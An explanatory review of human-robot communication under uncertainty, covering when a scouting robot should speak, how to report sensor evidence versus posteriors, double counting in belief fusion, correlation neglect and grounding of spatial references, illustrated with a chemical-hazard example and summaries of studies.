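After sending "red", the robot assigns a probability of θ1 × θ2 to the operator believing that the light is red. This formula leaves out the operator's earlier belief. If a link loses 30% of messages and the robot sends "red" twice, the chance that at least one message arrives is 91%. In the model, the probability stays at 0.7 however often the robot repeats the message, so the robot calculates no benefit from repeating an important warning.

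The robot never observes the operator's belief, so Renoux and colleagues reward it through a kind of bet. At each step it can declare that the light is a certain colour and that the operator believes so too. It gains a reward if both are true and pays a penalty otherwise. Let p be the robot's probability that the light is red, and q its probability that the operator believes the light is red. The expected payoff from betting on red is

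pq × reward − (1 − pq) × penalty

The designer chooses a threshold β and sets the penalty so that the robot breaks even when pq = β²:

penalty = reward × β² / (1 − β²)

With a reward of 10 and β = 0.8, the penalty is 17.8.

Renoux and colleagues want the robot to bet only when p and q are both above β, but the payoff depends only on their product. With β = 0.8, the product has to exceed 0.64. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.95, the product is 0.665, so betting is worthwhile even though the robot is less than 80% sure of the colour. If the robot is certain that the operator believes "red" (q = 1), p only has to exceed 0.64. A designer who wants the robot to be at least 80% sure in every case would need to raise β to about 0.89 or check the two beliefs separately.

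A low β is worse because, at β = 0.6, the robot could collect its reward without ever looking at the light. A green light turns red with probability 0.8 and a red one turns green with probability 0.1, so the light is red about 89% of the time in the long run. The robot can send "red" once and keep betting on red. The product only has to exceed 0.36, and a wrong bet carries a penalty of just 5.6, so a trip to check the light is not worth the time. The operator then receives a report that isn't based on a reading and can't distinguish it from a report by a robot that looked. At β = 0.9, the robot could never become confident enough about green. Thresholds of 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green worked best with perfect communication.

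Renoux and colleagues tested the effect of lost messages by simulating an operator who raised the alarm whenever the message "red" arrived. They compared the robot with a central planner that controlled both the patrol and the alarm.

| Messages lost | Result |
|---|---|
| None | As good as the central planner |
| 1% | No significant difference |
| 10% | Good on average, but more variable |
| 30% | Robot stopped reporting green and still reported red |

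The thresholds were chosen separately for each loss rate to get the best result, so the robot's robustness depends on the designer knowing the loss rate.

At 30% loss, the robot stopped reporting green because green was the rarer colour and the robot could not reach the threshold for reporting it. Green was also the harmless colour in this corridor, so the operator still heard about danger. In a building where chemicals are rare, the same calculation could stop the robot from reporting danger unless the designer set a lower threshold for it.

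When θ2 was 0.7, the robot sent more messages to keep the operator's belief up to date. Raising the penalty for each message from 1 to 3 made it send fewer. Renoux and colleagues acknowledge that θ2 is hard to set and that one number is a crude summary of how a person's beliefs change. The robot also cannot use the operator's replies, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of facts to report.

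The model also rewards agreement between the robot and the operator whether or not that agreement affects a decision. In the chemical example, it would reward the robot for reporting an alarm to someone who was already going to wear gear.

### Using information without sharing it

Unhelkar and Shah, in *ConTaCT* (2016), judge a message by its effect on the team's result. In their simulations, rescuers cross a grid to reach a person before a deadline. Their map is out of date, and each rescuer can see only the neighbouring squares. A rescuer who finds a mistake in the map estimates the team's reward for three choices:

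- ignore the discovery and keep to the current route;
- change route without telling anyone;
- change route and send the corrected map to everyone, which has a cost.

The rescuer chooses the best option, or, if several tie, whichever of them is highest on this list. Each rescuer makes the estimates using a model of what the others know, much like the robot's estimate of what the human believes.

Unhelkar and Shah compared ConTaCT with a rule that made rescuers share a discovery before acting on it. Under that rule, silence always means that the rescuer has not changed route. Under ConTaCT, a rescuer can change route without telling teammates, so they have to guess whether a silent rescuer is still where they expect. The planner counts this risk as a disadvantage when it considers a silent change of route.

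The table gives the results when each message cost 1.

| Grid and team | Trials | Completed: ConTaCT | Completed: share first | Completed: no messages | Messages: ConTaCT | Messages: share first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, two rescuers | 50 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 × 10, five rescuers | 50 | 35 | 39 | 26 | 32 | 95 |
| 25 × 25, five rescuers | 20 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 53 |

ConTaCT cut messages by at least 60% in every setting. Even when messages carried no penalty, teams on the middle grid sent 43 instead of 112. On the smallest and largest grids, though, ConTaCT teams completed no more rescues than teams that never communicated. On the middle grid, they completed nine more than those teams but four fewer than the share-first teams. Giving up four rescues to send fewer messages would be a poor trade unless messages carried a very heavy penalty.

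Unhelkar and Shah argue that messages burden human listeners, but all the rescuers in these tests were software agents with perfect sensors. Shah said in Hardesty's *Enabling human-robot rescue teams* (2016) that they had not yet tried the method with people. She expected a human-robot team to "fail miserably" if the system kept giving the person spurious information.

### What an interruption costs

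Four years later, the same group tested a communication planner with people. Unhelkar, Li and Shah, in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020), make a message more expensive if it comes soon after the previous one. If t is the time since the last message and h is the length of the interruption interval, the cost within that interval is

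cost = a × b^(1 − t/h)

and after that it is a. They set a to 1, b to 15 and h to 3 seconds. A second message sent immediately costs 15, one sent after 1.5 seconds costs 3.9, and one sent after 3 seconds costs 1.

In the chemical example, suppose a is 0.1 and the other values stay the same. A clear message is then worth 0.46 before subtracting the penalty for interrupting, so the robot should wait about 1.3 seconds after its previous message before sending it.

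In the experiment, 15 people made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice in the same workspace. The robot could say where it was going, ask where the person was going, or ask the person to use a particular spot.

| Robot's policy | Average messages | Average time | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 95.4 s | −292 |
| Handwritten rules | 4.4 | 98.7 s | −312 |
| Planner | 5.4 | 88.4 s | −236 |

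The planner sent more messages than the handwritten rules did and earned a significantly better reward than either alternative. Differences in time were not statistically significant, and participants' ratings did not differ. The number of messages is evidently a poor guide to how well a robot communicates. However, both partners could see the whole kitchen, so the robot's messages were about plans, not hidden facts.

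A formula based only on the time since the last message leaves out what the person is doing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which Bailey and colleagues interrupted people working at a computer. People took longer to finish, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a task than when interrupted at natural breaks.

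*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested a voice assistant that took the passenger's activity into account. In virtual reality, 41 people rode in a simulated driverless car while watching the road or using a phone. One version of the assistant announced every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, spoke after 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found this selective version more appropriate and much less interrupting, and they trusted both versions about equally. The study supports selective speech, but it doesn't show that a robot can choose when to speak, because the researchers had chosen the response to each situation in advance. The passengers also never had to act on a message, so they could not be harmed if the assistant stayed silent when it should have spoken.

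Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a humanoid robot that had access to information about the room that the people lacked. For half the pairs, the robot spoke only to pass on scheduled hints or to answer when someone said its name. For the others, it responded to everything anyone said and spoke up after 90 seconds without interaction. The talkative robot averaged 98 interactions per session, compared with 29 for the quieter one. Ten of the 14 pairs with the talkative robot escaped, compared with 13 of 14 with the quieter one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

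The results for individual puzzles are more suggestive. On the second puzzle, about which the robot had no special knowledge, participants with experience of language models took an average of 906 seconds with the talkative robot and 581 with the quiet one. On the third, which required names that the robot knew, participants with experience of robots took 247 seconds with the talkative robot and 599 with the quiet one. These results fit the idea that speaking up helps when the robot knows something useful and hinders when it does not. But Vitry and colleagues compared many subgroups, and some differences of this kind will appear by chance.

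In simulated tasks with AI agents, *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) found that agents did best if they chose when to communicate. Agents that never communicated took more steps because they lacked information, and so did agents that always communicated, because they kept interrupting the work.

How the robot communicates matters too. In *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025), 84 people practised resuscitation in small teams with a robotic medical cart that a researcher secretly controlled. The cart could speak or flash the lights on its drawers. Participants found it most useful when it said which drawer held an item and used lights to remind them about medication. People can notice a flashing light without stopping a conversation, so lights are well suited to repeating a reminder.

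Asking people to confirm that they received a message would help with lost messages, but it interrupts them again. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants found a robot's explicit confirmations tiring even when it had understood them correctly, especially when little was at stake. One participant "just wanted to press a skip button" and hear confirmations only when a misunderstanding was foreseeable.

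Suppose that in the running example the link loses 10% of messages, and the robot can successfully resend any message the human does not confirm. For an all-clear message to a cautious human, confirmation saves an average of 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046 minutes, or about 3 seconds. For an alarm to a human who would otherwise go in unprotected, it saves an average of 0.1 × 12.8 = 1.28 minutes, or about 77 seconds. If confirming takes five seconds, the robot should ask for it only after an alarm.

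Too little communication can also create work for the human. Patel and Chernova include the effort of supervising an untrusted robot among the burdens a robot should try to reduce. A human who is unsure what the robot's silence means may keep calling to check, which could take more time than a short report.

No single setting for when the robot speaks will suit everyone. *When Should AI Chime In?* asked people in group chats when an AI should have contributed. Their answers persistently differed, and the paper treats this as real variation in preferences, so it accepts more than one moment as right.

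### How long the robot can wait

Robots that signal their intentions usually do so as early as possible. Lo, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, argue that this can be wasteful. In their study, a person and a robot walked together to a destination that only the robot knew. The possible destinations were along a corridor. Until the pair neared the first entrance, the person should walk straight ahead whatever the destination, so knowing it earlier had no value. Signalling was also easier near the entrance, where a small change of direction was enough to show that the robot was going further.

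Their planner predicts what an uncertain partner will do, including stopping in front of the first entrance, and signals when the benefit to the team outweighs the drawbacks. They compared it with "legible motion", in which the robot exaggerates its early movements to reveal its goal. Participants rated the new planner equal or higher on all 18 questions, and rated it clearer about the robot's intentions even though it could reveal them later than legible motion would.

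Waiting was safe in this study because a missed signal would have added only a few steps. But a robot that waits until the last moment to report an alarm may not have time to resend a lost message.

Speaking also takes time. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) allows about 0.3 seconds per word. At that rate, the warning "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right" takes more than 3 seconds, although the driver could start to react after the first four words. Their model tracks when the person has heard enough to act, how long they take to react and how long they keep following the instruction. In simulated piloting, driving and cooking, an assistant that planned for these delays improved success rates by more than 40% over methods that ignored them. The humans were also simulated, and a language model estimated how quickly they would understand each word.

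Tanjim and colleagues saw the same problem with real people in their pilot study. When the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", participants often started searching through the drawers before it finished speaking. They shortened the message to "Drawer 1" for the main study.

In the chemical example, the robot's deadline for speaking depends on what it has to report. An all-clear reading is useful only until the human has put on the gear. After that, taking the gear off before going in would save no time, because they will have to take it off eventually, and it would add a small risk. An alarm for someone without gear is useful until they step inside, provided they have time to hear it and stop.

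## What to send: readings, evidence or conclusions

Once the robot decides to report an alarm, it can send the reading, the likelihood, its posterior or a recommendation. Any of these can lead the human to the right decision, but each requires the human to know different things.

Suppose the team moves to a district where only one building in 50 contains chemicals. The sensor and the losses stay the same. The prior is now 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so the human goes in without gear unless the robot reports something. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by nine, from 1:49 to 9:49, which raises its probability to 0.155. Going in unprotected then has an expected loss of 3.1, compared with 1 for wearing gear, so the human should put the gear on.

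### Four ways to report one alarm

| Message | Example | What the human must know | What the human loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Alarm" | The sensor's error rates and their own prior | Anything else the robot knows, such as that the sensor is wet |
| Likelihood | "Nine times as probable if there are chemicals" | Their own prior | The reading, and with it a way to check the robot's sensor model |
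| Posterior | "15.5% chance of chemicals" | The robot's prior | How much of the figure comes from the reading |
| Recommendation | "Wear your gear" | How reliable the robot's advice is | The probability as well as the evidence |

A reading is most useful to someone who knows how reliable the sensor is. A human who thinks the sensor gives false alarms in 40% of clean buildings, when the true figure is 10%, would multiply the odds by 2.25 instead of 9. The human would then put the probability at 0.044 and leave the gear off.

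Sending the likelihood avoids this mistake because the robot does that part of the calculation. One ratio is enough when there are two possible states, but if the leak could be in any of ten rooms, the robot has to send a number for each room. The evidence can take up more space than the reading. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) simulated three robots mapping a field of measurements. Each evidence message took about 18.9 kilobytes, while the raw observations would have taken 17.2 bytes. With the larger message, the receiver didn't need a model of the sender's sensor.

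A posterior is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which prior and evidence produced it. A robot could reach a posterior of 0.155 from a prior of 0.02 and an alarm, from a prior of 0.62 and a clear reading, or from a prior of 0.155 and no reading. A human with their own information needs to know which of these happened. Engineers still have reasons to send posteriors. *Federated Posterior Sharing for Multi-Agent Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Wang, Wu and Imani, 2025) shares them instead of raw data to protect privacy and reduce communication.

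A recommendation requires the least arithmetic but discards the most information. The robot gives the same instruction whether the probability is 0.06 or 0.99. The instruction also depends on the losses the robot assumes, which may differ from the human's and which someone could deliberately skew. If the robot's prior were 0.4, it would recommend gear after either reading, so the recommendation would provide no evidence about the building.

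### Treating advice as evidence

A receiver can still learn something from a recommendation by asking how probable it would be in each possible state. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, do this for a software agent that receives suggestions from a person or another machine. They assume that the adviser suggests an action with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × value of the action in the true state)

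The number λ measures the adviser's reliability. At λ = 0 the suggestions are random, and when λ is large the adviser almost always suggests the best action.

In the chemical example, the value of an action is the negative of its loss. The table shows what a human with a prior of 0.02 should believe after hearing "wear your gear".

| Assumed λ | Chance of this advice in a clean building | Probability of danger after the advice |
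|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.75 |

The same three words justify very different beliefs, depending on how reliable the human thinks the robot is. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore have the agent learn λ along with the state of the world. They tested this in RockSample, a standard problem in which a simulated rover decides which rocks to sample. Higher scores are better.

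| How the rover handled suggestions | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Received none | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Used them without modelling reliability | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumed a good adviser | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Assumed a poor adviser | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Learned the adviser's reliability | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Overestimating the adviser left the rover worse off than having no advice, while underestimating the adviser lost only one point. The simulated advisers followed the same formula that the rover used to interpret them, so learning the reliability of a real robot or person would probably be harder. A human would also need many recommendations and a way to find out which were right.

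### How an alarm can lower the human's estimate of danger

With a posterior, the main risk is that the human treats it as new evidence. Suppose the robot sends its posterior of 0.155, which is odds of 9 to 49. The human, who also knows that few buildings in the district are dangerous, then multiplies their own prior odds by the robot's posterior odds:

1/49 × 9/49 = 9/2401, or a probability of about 0.004

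Hearing about an alarm lowered the human's estimate from 0.02 to 0.004. The human had double counted the low prior, and the second count outweighed the alarm. Few people multiply odds in their heads, but someone who hears "15%" and thinks "it must be less than that, because this is a safe district" is making the same mistake.

Of 1,000 buildings, 20 contain chemicals. The sensor gives 116 alarms, 18 of them correct. A human who uses the alarms properly loses 156: 116 from wearing gear and 40 in the two dangerous buildings the sensor misses. A human who double counts never wears gear and loses 400, as much as a human without a robot.

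Counting the prior twice reverses the decision after an alarm whenever the shared prior is between about 0.6% and 7%. In the original district, where the prior is 20%, the mistake lowers the probability after an alarm from 69% to 36%, but the human still wears gear. A team could therefore train there for months without noticing the problem.

One fix is for the robot to send only the change in its log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which leaves its prior out of the message. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The human's prior log-odds are ln(1/49) = −3.89, the alarm adds ln 9 = 2.20, and the total of −1.69 corresponds to a probability of 0.155.

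The other fix is for the human to divide the robot's posterior odds by the shared prior odds, which recovers the likelihood ratio (9/49 ÷ 1/49 = 9). This works only if the human knows the robot's prior. If both partners started from the same prior and the human has no evidence of their own, the human can replace their own belief with the robot's posterior.

Neither repair prevents the human from counting one reading twice. If the robot resends an alarm because the human did not confirm it, and the human mistakes the repeat for a new alarm, the odds rise to 81 to 49, a probability of 0.62. A repeated message should therefore identify the reading it refers to.

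### Agents that convince each other

Double counting gets worse when partners keep exchanging beliefs. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, set out the case for such exchanges. They simulated three sentinels sitting back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon, while a possible predator circled them. At every step, each sentinel broadcast its probabilities for where the predator was, and the others took these in as if they were observations. In logarithms, and before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, each sentinel's belief is

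own evidence + own prior + the sum of the others' evidence and priors

The sentinels benefited from communicating. The third sentinel did not see the predator until step five of eight, but with communication it had worked out the predator's location by step three. The first sentinel, which had seen the predator from the start, did slightly worse for one step because of what the others broadcast.

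Friston and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which agents pool independent observations but can still disagree because their priors differ. Their sentinels also adopt each other's priors and so reach a consensus, which the paper compares to a "hive mind". A sentinel does not receive its own broadcasts, so it does not directly count its own belief twice. But that belief can come back in the next broadcast from another sentinel that has absorbed it.

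*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can go wrong. Its simulated agents searched a network of locations for an object, using a sensor that was right 80% of the time. In one test, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at one of two locations, and restrictions on their movement kept them from gathering more evidence about it. Both became more and more confident as they exchanged posteriors. In another test, four agents started with a strong belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and failed to see it, but their partners' messages outweighed their own observations, and they never ruled the location out.

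A small example shows how both effects arise. Two robots have taken no readings, and each puts a probability of 0.6 on a leak being in building A rather than building B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. They exchange odds, and each multiplies its own by its partner's, which gives 2.25 to 1. After three such exchanges the odds are about 26 to 1, a probability of 0.96. One robot then scans building A and detects no leak, which reduces its odds to 2.8 to 1. When its partner next sends odds of 26 to 1, the robot multiplies again and reaches 73 to 1, so it is more confident that the leak is in A than it was before the scan.

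When Çatal and colleagues then had the agents send only the likelihood of their latest observation, so that each served as an extra sensor for the others, both effects disappeared. However, in a broader test of every combination of starting points and object locations, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors, and both did better than agents that did not communicate. The researchers had chosen starting beliefs to provoke the failures, which may be uncommon when searchers start with no strong opinion. Rescue teams seldom start that way, because they usually arrive with a map, a tip or a theory about where the danger is.

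### Exact fusion and its limits

Wu and colleagues give a rule for combining the beliefs of any number of robots without double counting. The robots start from a shared belief, work separately for a while and then synchronise. If there are n robots, the correct combined belief is proportional to

(product of the n separate posteriors) ÷ (shared belief)^(n − 1)

Each posterior contains one copy of the shared belief, so the division leaves exactly one. In log-odds, the rule is to add each robot's change to the old shared value.

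Suppose three robots with independent sensors scan one building in the district with the prior of 0.02, and all three get an alarm. Multiplying their posterior odds gives odds of (9/49)³, a probability of 0.006. Dividing that product by the prior odds twice, so that the prior is counted only once, gives odds of 729/49, a probability of 0.94.

Adding changes is also safer than dividing when the radio link is poor. If one robot's change is late or never arrives, the sum is still a valid belief based on the evidence that did arrive. Dividing by an out-of-date shared belief can produce impossible results, such as negative counts.

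The rule is exact under three assumptions:

- The robots' observations are independent once the true state is fixed, and no robot's actions affect what another senses or how it moves.
- All the robots hold the same belief at the first synchronisation.
- Their beliefs take a mathematical form in which new evidence can simply be added, as it can for log-odds.

Independence is the most doubtful of these for a chemical sensor. If a cleaning product sets off one detector, it will probably set off the other two, so three alarms are little more evidence than one. Wu and colleagues note that if sensor noise were correlated, the robots would have to track where each piece of evidence came from.

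Exact fusion also doesn't stop robots from wasting effort by exploring the same place, because it only combines their findings afterwards. Robots with the same belief will all pick the same place as most worth exploring and go there. Suppose a building has even odds of containing chemicals. One reading from a sensor that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits of information, and a second adds only 0.21. Two robots that plan separately will each predict a gain of 0.53 bits, but together they gain only 0.74.

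Wu and colleagues solve this by having the robots commit to their plans one at a time. Each robot announces what evidence it expects to collect, so the next can take that into account. They tested fusion and planning separately, each with three robots.

| Fusion | Planning | RockSample score | Times robots gathered evidence on the same rock | Error in mapping a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Separate | 31.4 | 10.2 | 0.727 |
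| Exact | Separate | 31.4 | 10.1 | 0.330 |
| Naive | Coordinated | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.564 |
| Exact | Coordinated | 34.2 | 5.8 | 0.129 |

In RockSample, exact fusion made the robots' beliefs accurate but did not improve their score. Naive fusion counts the prior more than once, but each rock had even odds of being good, so the prior favoured neither answer. When the robots started with a prior that was too pessimistic, exact fusion raised the score from 26.5 to 30.9. In the mapping task, naive fusion made the robots so overconfident that they stopped exploring.

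Coordination based on expected information was not always best. On real temperature readings from a laboratory, which the robots' model fitted poorly, exact fusion with coordinated planning left an error of 0.354, compared with 0.292 when each robot took the part of the area nearest to it.

A human and a robot with a shared picture of a building can also waste effort by both going to the room they are least sure about. The robot should therefore report where it is about to look as well as what it has found, or plan around the person's route, as Goodrich and Yi propose for a robot wingman.

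### When both partners have seen the same thing

Sending only the evidence keeps the shared prior out of the report, but the human may already have some of the same evidence and count it twice. Suppose the building in the safer district has its windows open, which is three times as common in clean buildings as in dangerous ones. The human sees this and lowers the odds of danger from 1/49 to 1/147. The robot's camera also sees the windows, and the robot combines them with the alarm and reports that its evidence favours danger by 9 ÷ 3 = 3 to 1. The human multiplies 1/147 by 3 and gets odds of 3/147, a probability of 0.02, which is too low to call for gear. Counting the windows once would give odds of 9/147, a probability of 0.058, which is high enough to call for gear.

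Economists call this mistake correlation neglect: people treat overlapping sources as if they were independent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who answers a yes-or-no question with help from an AI. Each has a collection of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap adds the two sources of evidence together:

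total = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

β is the person's trust in the AI, where 1 means the person gives the AI full weight. Capability, τ, measures how much evidence each side has. Either side working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a side with a capability of 1 is right 76% of the time.

If the overlap is λ, the AI makes the person less accurate whenever its capability is below

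(β + 2λ − 2) / β × the person's capability

If this number is negative, the AI's signal never hurts. Kong and colleagues also derive an upper threshold, above which the AI alone is more accurate than the person with the AI. The table gives both thresholds as multiples of the person's capability.

| Overlap | Trust (β) | Withhold the AI's signal below | Let the AI decide alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
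| 50% | 1 | Never | 1.62 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Never | 1.41 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

The signal to withhold is therefore a weak one that mostly repeats what the person already knows. Low trust gives some protection, because the person gives less weight to evidence they would otherwise count twice. But the harm from showing a weak signal is small. With 90% overlap, full trust and an AI with 0.4 times the person's capability, accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.2%, and the loss under full trust never exceeds about 1.5 percentage points in this model. The model counts both kinds of error equally, though, so the loss could matter more where a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless precaution.

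Kong and colleagues checked the model against 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with an AI's help. Accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with help. The workers gave the AI's evidence about 29% of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored the overlap completely. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. At that level of trust, the AI could make workers less accurate only if the overlap exceeded about 86%, so the experiment was far from the conditions in which, under the model, the AI should stay silent.

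A simulated rule that weighed the two sources properly would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, but for the weaker Llama model it did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the workers having read the AI's actual answer and judged its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. This is a reason to send some of the evidence along with any probability.

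In the chemical example, the human has no detector, so a message based only on the robot's sensor doesn't overlap with what the human knows. Overlap becomes a problem when the robot also includes things the human can see, so it should leave those out or list them separately. The line-of-sight checks that estimate what a person has seen could also identify the evidence both partners share.

### The human as a sensor

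Humans also notice things that the robot misses, and the robot can use their reports through the same mathematics. In *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion*, Kaupp (2008) turns these reports into likelihoods with "Human Sensor Models", which describe how probable a person's statement is in each state of the world. The robots combine these likelihoods with their own readings. Kaupp demonstrated the method outdoors with a ground vehicle, an aircraft and two operators. In a separate navigation task, the robot asked its operator for help only when the expected benefit outweighed the drawbacks of asking, and this worked better than ordinary remote control.

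Suppose that, in the original district, the robot gets a clear reading and the human reports a smell that is five times as likely near a dangerous building as near a safe one. The robot multiplies its odds of danger, 1 to 36, by five, which gives a probability of 0.12, so the human should put on the gear.

Ahmed's group at the University of Colorado took the idea further. Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, had 36 people help a simulated drone catch a moving target within 15 minutes. Each person could watch seven cameras, draw and label areas on a map, and make statements such as "the target is inside the mountains". The drone turned each drawing into a set of likelihoods for "near", "north of" and so on, and updated its belief by the rule

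new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood of the drone's reading × likelihood of the human's statement

| Human's role | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 40 |
| Answered the drone's questions | 28 of 36 |
| Volunteered information | 32 of 36 |
| Did both | 35 of 36 |

People answered only 57% of the drone's questions on average, and how often they answered had no clear effect on how quickly the drone caught the target. People who answered more accurately helped the drone catch the target sooner, although accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation. In separate simulations, the drone did slightly better when it underestimated the human's accuracy than when it overestimated it, which fits the results for the rover and its advisers.

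Human reports can also mislead. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (2021) warns that a robot searching for rock specimens may have more trouble finding them if it accepts mistaken human reports without question. It proposes assigning a probability to each object the person might have meant. If someone reports a leak "next to the drum" and there are two drums, the robot should spread the evidence over both. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) presents a way to convert a spoken description of a place into a likelihood that also reflects how vague the description is.

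The update rule that Burks and colleagues use assumes that the human's statement and the drone's reading are independent given the target's position. But their interface let people watch the drone's camera, and a person who reports what that video shows is giving the drone its own evidence back. In the chemical example, a robot with an alarm puts the probability of danger at 0.69 and says so. If the human replies "I'd say 70%" and the robot treats this as new evidence, its probability rises to 0.84 although neither partner has learned anything. The robot should ask what the human saw or smelled, not how dangerous they think the building is.

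People may also use a channel meant for observations to give instructions. One participant knowingly reported a false position for the target because the drone kept drifting towards a town and they wanted it to search elsewhere. The drone left the town, and a later, accurate report helped it catch the target. Burks and colleagues point out that the participant could have got the same result by truthfully reporting that the target was not in the town.

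## Making the report mean the same thing to both

The calculations so far assume that when the robot reports danger, both partners have the same place in mind and mean the same thing by "danger". If they don't, a human can weigh the alarm correctly and still walk through the wrong door. The assumption is risky when one partner is inside the building and the other is outside with an old map.

### Grounding

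Grounding is psychologists' term for how speakers establish that they have understood each other. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, for example by nodding, answering sensibly or doing the right thing. If either doubts that the listener understood, one of them asks a question or rephrases. What they establish this way becomes common ground, which both can rely on from then on.

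Grounding a report requires the human to show how they understood it, not just that they received it. Suppose the robot reports "chemicals behind the door on the left". Replying "copy" confirms only that the words arrived, but asking "the one by the stairs?" shows which door the human has in mind, so the robot can correct them if they have the wrong one.

*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* found that people tired of needless confirmations but valued explicit responses more in tasks where mistakes had serious consequences. Its 32 participants gave two robots instructions whose meaning depended on context, much as "It's dark in here" can mean "turn on the lamp" in the evening and "open the curtains" in the morning. The robots either said what they had understood or simply acted, and their interpretations were either right or wrong. When a robot misunderstood and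 simply acted, participants had to notice the mistake and repair it themselves.

A scouting robot reverses these roles. The human is now the listener and may act on the report right away, so the first sign of a misunderstanding may be that the human opens the wrong door.

Common ground can also go out of date. *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018) describes experiments in which a human commander knew a site only through the robot's laser map, its text replies and still photos sent on request. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) analyses a dialogue from a similar setting in which the robot had moved since its last photo, so the photo no longer matched what the robot saw. The commander asked for and received a new one. A scout that reports "the door ahead of me" after turning a corner creates the same problem, but the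 human may not know to ask for an update.

### Which door is on the left?

Suppose one of two rooms on opposite sides of a corridor contains chemicals, and each room is equally likely to be the one. The human and the robot stand at opposite ends of the corridor, facing each other. The robot's left is the human's right, so "the door on the left" means a different door depending on the reference frame, the viewpoint from which directions are taken. Research on this problem includes *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021).

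*Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026) proposes a way for robots to handle such descriptions when they talk to each other. In one example, an overhead observer can see an object behind a tree but cannot pick it up, and a robot on the ground can pick it up but may not see it. The robots can exchange only ordinary language, such as "left of the red tree and beyond the green rock", not coordinates or maps.

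The listener first works out L(x), how probable the sentence would be if the object were at place x. This is an average over the landmarks and reference frames the speaker might have meant. If there are two red trees, both stay in the calculation until further evidence rules one out. The listener then updates its belief:

new belief(x) ∝ old belief(x) × [κ × L(x) + (1 − κ) × U(x)]^α

κ measures how reliable this sender has been with this kind of message. U(x) spreads probability over every place the object could be, in case the message is wrong. The exponent α is below 1 when the message overlaps with evidence the listener already has, which reduces double counting. The listener ignores sentences it cannot interpret and messages it has already used.

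In the corridor, suppose the human thinks there is a 70% chance that the robot means its own left, and that κ is 0.98 and α is 1. The probabilities that each room contains the chemicals are:

- human's right: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70
- human's left: 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30

If the human needs to enter the room on their own left, they wear gear, because 0.30 is far above the threshold of 0.05. They would have worn it without the robot's report too, so the report didn't help them.

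Jian's robots choose among asking a clarifying question, acting, sending a message and staying silent. They pick the option with the highest expected net benefit to the team, much as the scouting robot decides whether to send a message.

The human could use the same rule to decide whether to ask "your left or mine?" With probability 0.7, the robot answers that it meant its own left. The probability of chemicals in the room the human wants to enter then falls to 0.01, and going in unprotected has an expected loss of 0.2 minutes. With probability 0.3, the robot answers that it meant the human's left, and the human wears gear, at a loss of 1 minute. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 minutes, compared with 1 minute if the human doesn't ask. Asking therefore saves 0.56 minutes, or about 34 seconds, and the exchange takes only a few seconds.

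The robot could save even those seconds by saying "the door next to the stairs", which identifies the same door from both ends of the corridor. "The door on your right" also works if the robot knows which way the human is facing.

Jian has not yet tested the method. In simulation, scripted robots picked up, loaded and delivered an object twice, and the software passed 59 tests of the environment and controls. These results show that the simulated robots work, but they don't yet have the parts that handle beliefs and dialogue. One planned experiment would copy the simulation just after a robot drops its object. In one copy, the robot waiting to carry the object away would update its belief after hearing about the drop, and in the other it would not. Comparing how often the waiting robot leaves without the object would isolate the effect of the update.

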